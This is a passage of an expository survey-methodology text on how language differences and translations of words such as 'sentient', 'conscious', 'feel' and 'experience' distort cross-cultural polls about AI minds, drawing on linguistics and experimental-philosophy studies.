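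The answers formed the same two groups in every country. People expected perception and experience, such as seeing, fear, hunger and pain, to develop early, and reflection and judgment, such as remembering events and making choices, to develop later. *Across Cultures, People Share Beliefs on How Children’s Minds Grow*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that Meng had expected some cultural differences and called the result "very unexpected".

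Meng's results seem to support two universal dimensions close to experience and agency, though he says that the pattern may not be universal. His online survey covered six countries, so it missed many of the places where people might group emotions differently. The United States is the only country included in both his study and Weisman's.

The question about age also affects which abilities are grouped together. Seeing goes with hunger because newborn babies do both, but when Weisman and colleagues asked about many kinds of beings, perception went with thinking. People might say that a phone with a camera sees, but it never gets hungry. Agreement about when children acquire their abilities is therefore weak evidence of which abilities people would expect a machine to have together.

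### What one score for a chatbot can hide

If people in one country group emotions with the body and people in another group them with the mind, their scores for experience will not mean the same thing. Suppose that respondents in three imaginary countries rate the same chatbot from 0 to 10, and that researchers average the ratings for hunger, pain, joy and pride into a score for experience:

| | Memory | Hunger | Pain | Joy | Pride | Experience score |
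|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Country B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Country C | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

People in A and B agree that the chatbot remembers well and has no bodily sensations. Only people in B think it can be proud, because they group emotions with mental abilities such as memory, while people in A group them with bodily sensations such as hunger. A researcher who saw only the experience scores might conclude that people in B are more inclined to see AI as a living thing, although they are just as sure as people in A that it feels no pain.

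B and C have the same score, but people in C half suspect that the chatbot can feel pain, while people in B don't suspect it at all. If a company proposed an experiment that would hurt any system capable of pain, people in C would have more reason to object than people in B. A new version of the chatbot with a better memory might also raise the experience score in B but leave it at 0 in A, even if nobody in either country had changed their mind about what an emotion is.

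Scoring bodily sensations and emotions separately would reveal these differences. A single score mostly reflects emotions and desires, at least with questions like those in the Fijian study. Of the ten abilities in that study's North American experience group, only hunger, pain and perhaps pleasure are clearly bodily.

The example of the imaginary countries depends on the assumption that people apply their usual groupings to chatbots. This is an inference, since most of the evidence concerns humans, animals and gods, but research on robots gives it some support. *Extraordinary entities* (Weisman, 2022) reviews studies in which people of all ages readily treated robots as able to remember, reason and plan. The findings on social and emotional abilities were mixed and seemed to depend more on age, culture and period. The place of these abilities in the groupings also varied most in the five-country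 study.

Weisman points out that robots are unusual because people explain robots' behavior by goals and memories but not by biological causes such as illness or growth. Asking people about robots could therefore show whether they think emotions need a living body. Gods and spirits raise a similar question, but believers already have traditions that describe what these beings feel, and few people have such a tradition for chatbots.

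Some people may judge whether something is an agent by its relationships rather than its inner abilities. Willard and McNamara cite research on the Ngöbe of Panama, who consider a thing's ecological and social relationships and count plants and some non-living things as agents. A Ngöbe respondent might judge a chatbot by how it deals with the people around it, which questions about hunger, memory and love would not capture.

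Researchers could test whether the difference in grouping extends to AI by asking people in Ghana and the United States whether a chatbot can feel hunger, pain, love or pride, or remember things. They would need to analyse these answers separately from answers about other beings. If, among people who think the chatbot can remember, Ghanaians are more likely than Americans to think it can love, the difference probably extends to AI.

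## Words for consciousness, sentience and feeling in other languages

Almost every language has everyday words for hunger and pain, so questions about them are fairly easy to translate. "Sentient" and "conscious" are harder. A language has what linguists call a lexical gap when it has no single word for what another language names with one. A survey translator can fill the gap with the nearest single word, which may cover different abilities, or with a phrase that spells out the meaning.

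### Languages without "mind" or "consciousness"

The philosopher Kathy Wilkes compared English with classical Greek, Chinese and Croatian in *"—", yishi, duh, um in zavest* (the title of the Slovene translation). She knew Greek well but hardly any Chinese or Croatian, so she relied on native speakers for those two.

The dash in Wilkes's title stands for Greek, which had no word for either "mind" or "consciousness". The nearest word to "mind" was *psyche*, which every living thing had, including grass. Chinese speakers can use *xin* (heart) or *jingshen* (spirit) for "mind", but have only an approximate word for "consciousness", *yishi*. Croatian has a good word for "consciousness", *svijest*, but Wilkes's advisers disagreed about "mind". A psychologist thought *um* was an exact match, while two philosophers found it too intellectual and preferred *duh*, though they admitted it wasn't quite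 right either. Wilkes thought *duh* sounded a little too spiritual.

English also lacked a word for consciousness until the seventeenth century. According to Wilkes, the earliest use of "conscious" for inner awareness in the Oxford English Dictionary is from a sermon of 1620. In 1651 the philosopher Thomas Hobbes still used the word to describe two or more people who know the same fact together. The noun "consciousness" appeared only in 1678.

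The Chinese case matters most for surveys about AI. Wilkes drew on a manuscript by Qiu Renzong, who described three modern uses of *yishi*:

- As the opposite of matter, it covers nearly everything psychological, including concepts, judgment, will and personality.
- As a technical term in psychology, it means the highest level of mental development, which is inseparable from language and supposedly unique to humans.
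- In a third use, it means being aware of something or realizing it.

A Chinese respondent who thinks a chatbot makes judgments could say it has *yishi* in the first sense. In the second sense she would have to say no, because the chatbot has mastered language but isn't human. She would also have to say no about dogs, which many English speakers consider obviously conscious. In the third sense she might say yes because the chatbot noticed a mistake in her question. Qiu's account is several decades old, and usage may have changed since AI became an everyday subject.

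### What a missing word shows

Wilkes thought these gaps cast some doubt on whether psychologists should treat consciousness as one of the main things they have to explain. She thought the gaps could prompt an inquiry but not prove anything, because every language lacks words that others have, and scientists need many terms, such as "electron", that ordinary speakers do without.

Her argument depends on a claim that defenders of consciousness often make, that everyone plainly knows they are conscious. That would make consciousness more like a tiger than an electron. People who live among tigers have a word for them, so if consciousness is just as plain, it is surprising that the Greeks had no word for it.

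A language may have no separate word for something its speakers notice every day if context or a short phrase makes the meaning clear. Spanish, for example, has no separate everyday word for a toe. Speakers use *dedo*, which also means finger, and add *del pie* ("of the foot") when they need to.

Wilkes's own account of Aristotle supports this reply. Aristotle wrote about pain, emotion, dreams, sleep and waking, and could say that someone "thinks he sees" a thing, but he had no single category that included all of these and excluded digestion and walking. In Wilkes's history, the category owes much to René Descartes, who sought beliefs no sceptic could shake and found them in his awareness of his own thoughts. This grouping may well be peculiar to a few centuries of European thought. That would be a reason to doubt its value to science, as Wilkes aimed to do, but not to think that the Greeks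 lacked inner lives or could not talk about them.

People can answer a survey question about pleasure and suffering using only ideas that Aristotle already had, but a question about consciousness in general requires a category that includes seeing, hoping and aching. Someone whose language has no word for that category can follow an explanation of it, but she may never have thought of those experiences as the same kind of thing. Her answer about AI would then be an opinion she formed while reading the question.

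In a commentary on the philosopher David Chalmers, Irvine recommends further developing linguistic methods such as Wilkes's to find out whether people everywhere share the same intuitions about consciousness. Word histories alone are too indirect to settle this, because they show what people found worth naming but leave out much of what they believed.

### "Mind" and "experience" as English words

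The linguist Anna Wierzbicka, in *Two levels of verbal communication, universal and culture-specific*, argues that "mind" is an English invention that scholars mistake for a fact about human beings. She writes that people in all cultures seem to agree that a person has a body and something else that nobody can see, but they differ about what it is. For modern English speakers, it is chiefly what a person thinks and knows with.

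The closest Danish word to English "mind", *sind*, has more to do with temperament and identity. Wierzbicka takes her examples from the linguist Carsten Levisen. A *sind* can be light or dark, and it can boil, but it can't be brilliant or inquiring. Danes can ask whether someone who lives near the border has a Danish or a German *sind*. In Trinidad, English "mind" became the creole word *mine*, and someone with a "good mine" is above all a good person, while "a good mind" in English means a clever one. If a survey asked whether a chatbot has a good mind, people in London would therefore be judging its intelligence, while people in Port of Spain would be judging its decency.

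Most AI surveys avoid the word "mind" in their questions but rely heavily on "experience". AIMS uses it to define sentience, and Dreksler and colleagues asked about "subjective experience". *"Experience" in John Searle's account of the mind* (Wierzbicka, 2006) describes it as a key word of English that often cannot be translated without distortion, even into other European languages. A German translator has to choose between *Erfahrung*, which often means what someone has learned from events, and *Erleben*, which means living through them. An AI trained on millions of conversations might seem to have a great deal of *Erfahrung* even to someone certain that it feels nothing.

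"Experience" is ambiguous in English too. It can mean what someone feels, or the skill built up over time, as when a plumber has 20 years' experience. According to Wierzbicka's analysis, English uses one word for both senses, while translators into some languages must choose between them.

### Words that every language may share

Wierzbicka's remedy is the Natural Semantic Metalanguage, a set of 65 simple meanings that she and her colleagues believe have an equivalent in every language. They include FEEL, THINK, KNOW, WANT, GOOD and BAD, written in capitals to show that they stand for meanings, not just English words. Linguists call them semantic primes because, on this theory, they have no simpler definition. Together with a small shared grammar, they are used to explain more complicated words.

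Wierzbicka, for example, defines "mind" as a part of a person that is not part of the body and that people can't see. When the person thinks, something happens in this part. Because of this part, "this someone can think many things about many things" and can know many things. Speakers of any language should be able to follow the definition, even if their language has no word for "mind".

Wierzbicka (2019), in *From 'Consciousness' to 'I Think, I Feel, I Know'*, applies the method to debates about consciousness. She advises Chalmers, and anyone else making claims about all human beings, to drop "consciousness" and "experience" and talk about thinking, knowing and feeling instead.

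Some linguists who work on particular languages dispute that the primes are universal, reporting that one or another has no equivalent in Yucatec Maya, Nepali, Pirahã (spoken in Amazonia), Dalabon (spoken in Australia), Hmong and even Spanish. Wierzbicka and her colleagues have answered these reports in detail. But exceptions are hard to establish because the theory allows the equivalent of a prime to be a word, part of a word or a set phrase. The list has also grown from 14 primes in 1972 to 65, mostly, Wierzbicka says, because of criticism by researchers within the school.

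The other objection is that words matter less than she thinks. According to Wierzbicka, Ray Jackendoff holds that the concept of rights is universal and that it is irrelevant that most languages lack a word for it. This is a stronger version of the reply to Wilkes, and it goes too far. People can use a phrase to express a concept their language has no word for, but the lack of a word is no reason to assume that everyone already has the concept.

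Asifa Majid, who prefers to compare meanings across languages using pictures and video clips, thinks only Wierzbicka's own school accepts her rule that meanings must be paraphrased. Wierzbicka replies that nobody can film a soul, and on this subject she is clearly right. Nicholas Evans, who made the claim about Dalabon, still thinks Wierzbicka's approach has gone further than any other towards a set of basic meanings that are valid across languages.

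A survey team can take Wierzbicka's advice without settling these disputes. It needs only a plain way to say "feel good" and "feel bad" in its respondents' languages, not all 65 universal meanings. THINK and KNOW would be less useful, because people already say that a chess program is thinking about its move and that a phone knows where it is. A yes to a question using either word would be weak evidence that someone believes a machine has an inner life.

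### How verbs of feeling behave in translation

Even FEEL may be less simple than it looks. *What it means to feel* compares 597 short passages of fiction in English, German, French, Spanish, Czech and Russian, each with a verb of feeling in at least one of the languages. It sorts them into 19 kinds of situation, the most common being emotions (150 passages), bodily sensations (78) and inferences, such as feeling that something odd is going on (62). A second person sorted 300 of the passages and disagreed with the first sorting on 69, so the boundaries between the kinds are somewhat fuzzy.

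In each language, one basic verb (or a closely related pair in Russian) could describe all 19 kinds of situation, so translators have an everyday equivalent of "feel". But the same verb covers grief, the touch of a hand on the shoulder and a hunch, so respondents may not know which of these "Can an AI feel?" refers to. Some might answer yes because a robot hand can have pressure sensors.

Translators also did not always keep the original passage's verb of feeling. They kept it more consistently for touch and bodily sensations than for emotions, which other verbs and adjectives can express directly. In some languages, asking whether an AI "is ever sad" may therefore sound more natural than asking whether it "feels sadness".

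The choice of verb can make a question about feeling sound like one about detection. German has a basic verb for feeling, *fühlen*, and another, *spüren*, which speakers tend to use for things outside themselves, such as a touch or someone's presence. Russian has a similar pair. Using *spüren* in a question about AI would make it easier to answer yes, since even a motion sensor can detect someone's presence. Translators also can't rely on a rule for matching verbs, because the verb used in one language did little to predict the verb used in another (0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction).

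The study can't test whether FEEL is universal, because all six languages are European and related to one another, and nearly half of the passages were originally in English. It mentions earlier research on Australian languages, many of which have one verb for sensations inside the body and another for touch. A translator working into one of those languages would have to choose between the two verbs, whereas the English "feel" covers both meanings.

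### Four words in six languages

The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2016), which is official in 24 languages, requires governments to take account of animal welfare because "animals are sentient beings". The German version uses *fühlende Wesen* ("feeling beings") for "sentient beings". The French and Spanish versions use *êtres sensibles* and *seres sensibles*. In both languages, *sensible* also means "sensitive" and can describe skin or a microphone.

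The Spanish word *sensible* can describe a being that feels or an instrument that responds to small changes. The second meaning causes no confusion in a law about cows, but an AI system is often an instrument, so a Spaniard could reasonably agree that it is *sensible* without attributing feelings to it. In *The Senses of Sentience*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad notes that French speakers have recently adopted the word *sentient* to avoid this ambiguity.

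The table gives usual translations of four English words in languages from four families: Indo-European (Spanish, German and Hindi), Afro-Asiatic (Arabic), Sino-Tibetan (Chinese) and Japonic (Japanese). The Japanese translation of "sentient" is one of three in WordReference's dictionary entry *sentient* (2025), which has phrases for recognizing, perceiving and knowing by the senses. The last column contains predictions based on the words' meanings, not measurements.

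| English | Language | Usual rendering | Other senses | Likely effect on an answer about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentient | Spanish | *sintiente*, *sensible* | *Sintiente* is rare; *sensible* also means sensitive | *Sensible* may draw a yes for a precise instrument or a tactful chatbot |
| | German | *empfindungsfähig* | Able to have sensations, including bodily ones | Close to English; may suggest nerves and draw a no |
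| | Hindi | *samvedanshil* | Sensitive, considerate | A considerate chatbot may count |
| | Arabic | *hassas* | Sensitive, touchy; a sensor | A machine with sensors may count |
| | Chinese | *you ganzhi* | Able to perceive; engineers use *ganzhi* for machine perception | A self-driving car may count |
| | Japanese | *chikaku shite iru* | Perceiving | A system with a camera may count |
| conscious | Spanish | *consciente* | Awake, aware of a fact; the noun *conciencia* also means conscience | The adjective may draw a yes for a well-informed AI, the noun a no for one without morals |
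| | German | *bewusst* | Deliberate | An AI that seems to act on purpose may count |
| | Hindi | *sachet* | Alert, watchful | A responsive AI may count |
| | Arabic | *wa'in* | Attentive, well informed | A knowledgeable AI may count |
| | Chinese | *you yishi* | Aware; deliberate | Depends on which of Qiu's senses comes to mind |
| | Japanese | *ishiki ga aru* | Awake, not in a faint | An AI that answers may count |
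| feel | Spanish | *sentir* | To hear, to smell, to regret | Close to English if the question names the feeling |
| | German | *fühlen* | To touch | Close to English |
| | Hindi | *mahsus karna* | To perceive, to realize | An AI that notices a user's mood may count |
| | Arabic | *sha'ara* | To notice, to be aware | As in Hindi |
| | Chinese | *ganjue* | To think, to have the impression | An AI that gives opinions may count |
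| | Japanese | *kanjiru* | To sense, to have the impression | As in Chinese |
| experience | Spanish | *experiencia* | Know-how; an event | A well-trained AI may count |
| | German | *Erfahrung*, *Erleben* | *Erfahrung* is also know-how | *Erfahrung* makes yes easier than *Erleben* does |
| | Hindi | *anubhav* | Know-how; a feeling | A yes is hard to interpret |
| | Arabic | *tajriba* | An experiment, a trial | An AI that has gone through trials may count |
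| | Chinese | *jingyan*, *tiyan* | *Jingyan* is know-how; *tiyan* is also trying out a product | *Jingyan* may draw a yes for a well-trained AI |
| | Japanese | *keiken*, *taiken* | *Keiken* is also know-how; *taiken* is first-hand | As in Chinese |

Many of these side meanings exist in English too. A conscious patient is awake, and a conscious decision is deliberate. Side meanings distort a comparison between countries only where they are more prominent in one language than in the other.

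"Sentient" is probably the word worst affected by translation. In English it is fairly unusual, and most people associate it with feeling or with intelligent robots in films. Several of its translations are ordinary words for being sensitive or able to perceive, which current machines plainly are in some sense. This matters because, as Chalmers suggests in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, mental words can be read as describing either what a system does or what it is like to be that system. "Pain" tends to bring the second reading to mind, while "see" is more likely to bring the first. He cites an experiment by Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery in which ordinary people were much more willing to say that a robot could see red than that it could feel pain.

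Translating "sentient" as "perceiving" or "conscious" as "alert" should therefore lead more respondents to say that AI has these qualities. *Conciencia* in its moral sense and the German *empfindungsfähig* may have the opposite effect, but most of the likely errors in the table make it easier to say yes. If translators choose the nearest single word, translation may account for some of the apparent willingness of people outside the English-speaking world to see minds in machines.

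This could affect the consciousness ratings in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' ten-country experiment, since five of its nine languages are in the table.

### One question translated two ways

Suppose a survey team wants to ask people in Mexico and Japan an AIMS-style question: "Do you think any AI that currently exists is sentient?" The Mexican translator considers *sintiente* too rare and *sensible* too close to "sensitive", so she chooses *consciente*, which everyone knows. The Japanese translator takes *chikaku shite iru* from the dictionary. Another pair of translators replaces the word "sentient" with its definition in plain language.

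| Language | Route | Question | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Single word | *¿Cree que alguna de las IA que existen actualmente es consciente?* | Do you think that any of the AIs that currently exist is conscious? |
| Spanish | Paraphrase | *¿Cree que alguna de las IA que existen actualmente puede sentirse bien o mal, por ejemplo, ser feliz o sufrir?* | … can feel good or bad, for example, be happy or suffer? |
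| Japanese | Single word | *Genzai aru AI no naka ni, chikaku shite iru mono ga aru to omoimasu ka* | Do you think that among present AIs there are any that perceive? |
| Japanese | Paraphrase | *Genzai aru AI no naka ni, ureshisa ya kurushisa o kanjiru koto ga dekiru mono ga aru to omoimasu ka* | … any that can feel such things as gladness or distress? |

All four questions are grammatical and easy to answer, so respondents would have no indication that two of them are not about feeling. The Spanish word makes the question about awareness, and the Japanese word makes it about perception.

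Now suppose that people in both countries, and in the United States, have exactly the same beliefs. In each country, 30 percent think that AI can perceive things, such as a pedestrian in front of a car, but has no inner life. Another 15 percent think that some chatbot has a dim point of view but that nothing ever pleases or hurts it. Ten percent think that some chatbot is occasionally happy or miserable. The other 45 percent think that AI does none of these things. If everyone takes the words literally, they will answer as follows:

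| Belief about current AI | Share | English, with the AIMS definition | Spanish *consciente* | Japanese *chikaku shite iru* | Either paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceives, but has no inner life | 30% | No | No | Yes | No |
| Has a point of view, but no pleasure or pain | 15% | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is sometimes happy or miserable | 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| None of these | 45% | No | No | No | No |
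| **Total answering yes** | | **10%** | **25%** | **55%** | **10%** |

The single words would lead researchers to report that belief in sentient AI is more than five times as common in Japan as in the United States, even though the paraphrases would correctly show no difference.

Defining the word beside the question would reduce the error. AIMS respondents saw a definition at the start of the survey and on every page where the word appeared, according to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024). But a translated definition may conflict with a familiar word's ordinary meaning. A Japanese respondent would read that perceiving means having positive and negative experiences, which it ordinarily does not, and some people would surely go by the meaning they know. The word "experiences" in the definition can also be misread. In Spanish, *experiencias negativas* can mean bad things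 that happen to someone, so a chatbot that people often insult might seem to have them.

The paraphrases have faults too. *Sufrir* can mean simply to undergo something, so a Spanish speaker may say that a server has "suffered" a breakdown. Both versions also use strong feelings as examples, so a person who thinks an AI has only faint likes and dislikes might say no to "gladness or distress", although such an AI would be sentient by the AIMS definition.

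The examples in a question can also make one population more likely to agree than another. In Weisman and colleagues' study, adults in Vanuatu grouped happiness with thinking, so they might more readily accept that a clever machine could be happy than that it could be in pain. Researchers could test whether the choice of example matters by asking about happiness and pain separately.

Paraphrase works less well for consciousness in the broad sense. Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents which of three capacities consciousness requires: perceiving and being aware of the world, having pleasant or unpleasant states, and having and acting on desires. Each is easier to translate than "conscious", and researchers could ask whether an AI has each one. But none captures the belief that a chatbot has a point of view without feeling pleasure or pain. "Perceiving and being aware of the world" comes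 closest, but a respondent could say yes to it just because an AI has a camera.

A translator could instead ask whether it feels like anything to be the chatbot. Harnad prefers "feel" in English, and thinks Thomas Nagel's essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" should have asked what it *feels* like. He regards seeing and thinking as felt states too, even when they are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, but many respondents may use the word more narrowly. A respondent might believe that a chatbot experiences words as she experiences colours, but still answer that it feels like nothing to be one because she thinks the words neither please nor hurt it.

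## What respondents take the words to mean

Dictionaries list a word's senses but don't show which one a respondent has in mind when answering a question about AI. To find out, philosophers and psychologists have asked ordinary speakers to judge short stories, sorted uses of a word in everyday prose, and asked people for their own definitions. Most of this research is on English, and it suggests that even English speakers often understand "experience" and "conscious" differently from the people who write surveys.

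### A robot that sees red but feels no pain

The robot experiment that Chalmers cites comes from Sytsma and Machery's *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2009). Participants read about an ordinary person or Jimmy, a simple robot that did not look human, doing something that would normally suggest seeing red or feeling pain. They then said whether the person or robot had seen red or felt pain. Philosophers tended to say that the robot did neither. People with little or no training in philosophy tended to say that it saw red but felt no pain.

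Philosophers put seeing red and feeling pain in one category, "phenomenal consciousness", because they think there is something it is like to do either. This is close to what Dreksler and colleagues meant by "subjective experience". Many philosophers think the category is obvious to anyone who has seen a colour and felt a pain. Sytsma (2013), in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, explains that if they are right, laypeople should treat the two states alike. Laypeople did not, and Sytsma and Machery concluded that they have a different conception of subjective experience, one closely linked to valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a state is).

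A question about subjective experience may make many respondents think of pleasure and suffering. If so, a survey meant to measure belief in conscious AI would partly measure belief in sentient AI.

### Whether laypeople lack the concept

Critics argued, as Chalmers does about "see", that laypeople may have meant only that the robot could tell red things from green ones. Sytsma tried adding other answers, such as that the robot "detected" red, but people still tended to say that it saw red. In *No Problem*, Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) extended the robot experiment across cultures and asked whether the robot "experienced red" or "experienced pain". Critics had expected the word "experience" to remove the difference between answers about red and pain, but laypeople still tended to say that the robot experienced red and to deny that it experienced pain.

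Chalmers admitted that "experience red" and "see red" differed less than he had thought. But he replied that most words in this area have several meanings, so people can have the concept even if no single word always expresses it.

A layperson could also share the philosophers' concept but disagree with them about robots. She might think a camera is enough for visual experience but that pain requires nerves.

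Sytsma and Machery pointed out how hard it is to infer a concept from survey answers. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz had asked people how natural various sentences about a company sounded, from 1 (weird) to 7 (natural). "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1, but "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" scored only 2.8. Knobe and Prinz took this as evidence that ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness and think companies lack it. Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, replied that a company can't smile, laugh or do most other things that show a feeling. When they asked students about behaviour instead, "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" scored 1.2 and "Acme Corporation is suing GenCorp" scored 6.2. People could therefore have been judging what companies can do, without thinking about whether they have an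 inner life.

Knobe and Prinz also described a chair that a sorceress had given a mind, so that it planned, made requests and complained when people carried out its requests badly. When asked whether each could feel happy or sad, people gave the chair an average rating of 5.6 and the company 1.8. A chatbot that pleads or complains is more like the chair than the company, so some people may credit it with feelings because of how it behaves.

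Other philosophers doubt that the experiments can settle whether ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness. Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, sees serious problems with their validity. Díaz (2021), in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, describes possible counter-evidence from a study by Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo. The more people in that study thought a phenomenon involved subjective experience, the less they expected science ever to explain it fully. That would be odd if they had no concept of phenomenal consciousness, though Sytsma and Ozdemir dispute this reading.

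The robot experiments are good evidence that laypeople don't spontaneously group seeing colours with feeling pain, but weak evidence that they can't. Either way, survey answers are hard to interpret, because someone who says that an AI "experiences" its surroundings may mean that its sensors register them or that it has an inner life, and the pollster would record a yes in both cases.

### Pain as a state of the body

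People may refuse to say that a robot feels pain partly because of what they think pain is. Most philosophers regard pain as a mental state, so they think unfelt pain is impossible. In *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, Reuter reviews studies in which most English speakers disagreed. In one study, 70 percent said that a soldier who noticed his wound only after a battle had pain during the fighting but did not feel it.

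Kim, Poth and colleagues (2016), in *Where is your pain?*, questioned 190 Americans in English and 196 South Koreans in Korean to see whether people in another culture also think of pain as bodily. They had some reason to expect a difference. For example, Korean women can develop a syndrome called *hwa-byung*, in which suppressed anger is felt as pain in the chest.

Participants read about Jack, who has a dull pain in his left arm. Doctors find nothing wrong with the arm but discover an infection in his liver. Participants were then asked whether the pain was in his liver, his arm, his mind, nowhere or none of these. About 77 percent of the Americans and 82 percent of the South Koreans placed it in the liver or the arm, and only 4 and 6 percent, respectively, placed it in his mind.

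In a second study, 93 people from each country rated each answer separately, so they could agree with several or be neutral. About 82 percent of the Americans and 83 percent of the South Koreans agreed with at least one answer that placed the pain in a part of the body. Only 11 percent of the Americans and 17 percent of the South Koreans agreed that it was in Jack's mind.

South Koreans in the first study were 13.5 percentage points more likely than Americans to choose the liver. The average ratings in the second study did not differ significantly, though there were again signs that Koreans preferred the liver more strongly. Kim and colleagues could have missed other small differences, since the margin of error for a gap between the two groups in the first study was about 8 points.

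The wording may also have discouraged people from placing pain in the mind, because saying in English that a pain is "in Jack's mind" can suggest that he is imagining it. But participants treated sound in much the same way. When a siren seemed to come from the left but was really on the right, nearly four fifths of each group placed the sound on the left or the right, and very few placed it in the listener's mind.

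This is some of the best evidence that two populations with different languages and traditions understand a word for a mental state in the same way. It may not extend to every language. Reuter mentions a dispute about whether a well-known puzzle about pain can be translated into Mandarin. In the puzzle, someone with a pain in their finger puts the finger in their mouth, and the question is whether the pain is then in their mouth too.

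People who think of pain as bodily might deny that a chatbot can be in pain just because it has no body, without considering whether it has an inner life. They might also say that a robot with a crushed hand has a pain it does not feel, as most people said of the soldier. Asking whether a machine can *feel* pain would avoid some of this confusion.

### "Experience" in everyday English

Philosophers often use "experience" for the whole category that includes pains, emotions and colours, believing that everybody uses the word this way. Sytsma and Fischer (2023), in *'Experience', Ordinary and Philosophical*, checked this in the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a collection of about a billion words from magazines, blogs, films and other sources. They took 100 random uses of "experience" and 100 of "experiences" from its non-academic parts, and the same numbers from its academic part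 and from ten leading philosophy journals.

Both researchers read each use in a passage of about 250 words and sorted it independently. They agreed on the main category 93 percent of the time and settled most disagreements by discussion. The table shows the everyday and philosophical results.

| What the word refers to | "experience", everyday | "experiences", everyday | "experience", philosophy | "experiences", philosophy |
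|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, skill or their source | 44% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| Events that someone takes part in or undergoes | 41% | 94% | 13% | 14% |
| Mental states or episodes | 3% | 2% | 35% | 75% |
| Verbs, or a community's shared past | 12% | 4% | 16% | 10% |

Everyday texts used "experience" in phrases such as working for a couple of years "to get experience" or wanting "a small-school experience". Only five of the everyday uses were nouns for something mental, and even those sounded academic. One quoted a psychoanalyst, and another came from a professor in a television interview. In articles on the philosophy of mind, by contrast, 86 percent of the uses of "experiences" referred to something mental.

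The 3 percent for everyday "experience" is a little low because the researchers counted verbs separately. Three of the ten everyday uses of "experience" as a verb in that sample concerned emotions, sensations or other mental processes, as when people "experience" paranoia. Including these raises the share to about 6 percent.

Rare use of a sense also does not prove that people would misunderstand it in a survey. Most people seldom use "bank" to mean the side of a river, but they understand it when someone says that a boat has hit the bank. In the same way, the word "subjective" and a careful definition can point respondents to the intended sense of "experience". Sytsma and Fischer's results therefore give reason for caution about questions that use "experience" without such help.

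The words "positive" and "negative" in the AIMS definition of sentience help respondents somewhat, because they suggest that the experiences please or hurt someone. But in everyday English "experience" usually means an event, so Americans could misread the definition as easily as Spanish speakers could, and count users' insults as a chatbot's negative experiences.

Translation can make such a problem harder to see. Suppose that in each of two countries, 10 percent of people think that some chatbot has pleasant or unpleasant feelings. In the English-speaking country, a quarter of respondents take "negative experiences" to mean bad events, and all of them say yes. The rest understand the question as intended, and 10 percent of them say yes:

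English result = 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 10% = 32.5%

In the other country, the translator has used a phrase that can only refer to feelings, so the result is 10 percent. Researchers who treat the English version as the standard might blame the translator for the 22.5-point gap, although her question was the better one. A more literal translation would have closed the gap by repeating the flaw in the English wording.

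### What people mean by "consciousness"

"Consciousness" is not much of an everyday word either. Reuter counts about 21,000 uses in the same American corpus, but roughly 13,000 come from academic articles and science blogs, and many of the others mean being awake. In a database of tens of thousands of conversations with children and adolescents, he found "hurt" 4,348 times and "conscious" once, when a nine-year-old was reading a story. He therefore favours asking about particular states, such as pain and joy, and seeing which ones people group together.

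Graziano and Christian, in *Consciousness*, asked 202 people recruited through Prolific, "In your own words, what is consciousness?" They sorted the ideas in each answer and found that most answers contained several.

| Idea in the answer | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Awareness | 62% |
| Understanding, thought or deep processing of information | 34% |
| Choosing or controlling actions | 33% |
| Relations with other people, or morality | 24% |
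| Being awake or alert | 19% |
| Perceiving through the senses | 18% |
| Subjective feeling or experience | 16% |
| Something mystical or spiritual | 10% |

Only about one in six respondents explicitly mentioned what most philosophers consider central to the concept. Graziano and Christian point out that others may have meant the same thing but lacked the words for it. In all, 74 percent mentioned awareness, perception or subjective feeling.

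The true share could be anywhere between those figures, because "awareness" is as ambiguous as "consciousness". A chatbot is aware of a user's question in the sense that it takes the question into account. Under many of these definitions, a person could call today's AI conscious because it processes information or makes choices, whether or not she thinks it has an inner life.

Graziano and Christian also see a risk in defining the word. An interviewer would have to separate subjective experience from merely receiving and processing information, and someone who had never made that distinction might find it clever and adopt it on the spot. Dreksler and colleagues' definition probably brought their respondents closer to answering the same question, but it may also have led some of them to adopt the distinction in this way.

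### Open answers from South Africa

For *Interconnected consciousness*, a master's thesis at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, Hall (2025) asked 125 Africans what consciousness is, what it is for, and under what conditions, if any, they would consider an AI system conscious. They could write up to 500 words on each question, but half of their definitions of consciousness were about 30 words or fewer.

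Hall sorted respondents' definitions of consciousness into three themes. Awareness of oneself and one's surroundings was by far the most common, as it was in Graziano and Christian's study. People also described consciousness as thinking used to make decisions and solve problems, or as a link to something beyond the physical world, such as God.

He had expected participants to describe consciousness in more collective terms than Western theories do, and some did. A few referred to *ubuntu*, an African philosophy of shared humanity, and one called consciousness "the ability to have a sense of connectedness to humanity". But the sample is poorly suited to testing how African and Western ideas differ, because about 89 percent of the participants were South African, most were students at one university, and about 78 percent gave English as their main language. Their definitions may resemble those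 in Graziano and Christian's study partly because the two groups share a language and years of formal education.

Hall also classified the answers about AI:

| View of AI consciousness | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Impossible or unlikely ever to happen | 34.4% |
| Possible, under conditions not yet widely met | 37.6% |
| AI is already conscious or meets the conditions | 18.4% |
| Unsure, or thinks nobody can know | 9.6% |

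Hall inferred these views from what people had written instead of having them choose from a list, so the percentages are rougher than those from a poll. He found no significant link between the views and age, gender, religion or any of the other four traits he tested, but with so few people he could have missed any link that wasn't strong.

The reasons people gave are more informative than the percentages. Some said that a conscious AI would need to know that it exists, and others that it would need emotions, a body or the ability to defy its programming on ethical grounds. One participant wrote that a fridge is "in a way 'conscious' of its temperature", because it responds to its thermostat, but that an AI would not be conscious on a deeper level. She could have given either answer to a yes-or-no question without changing her view.

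### Asking everyone in English

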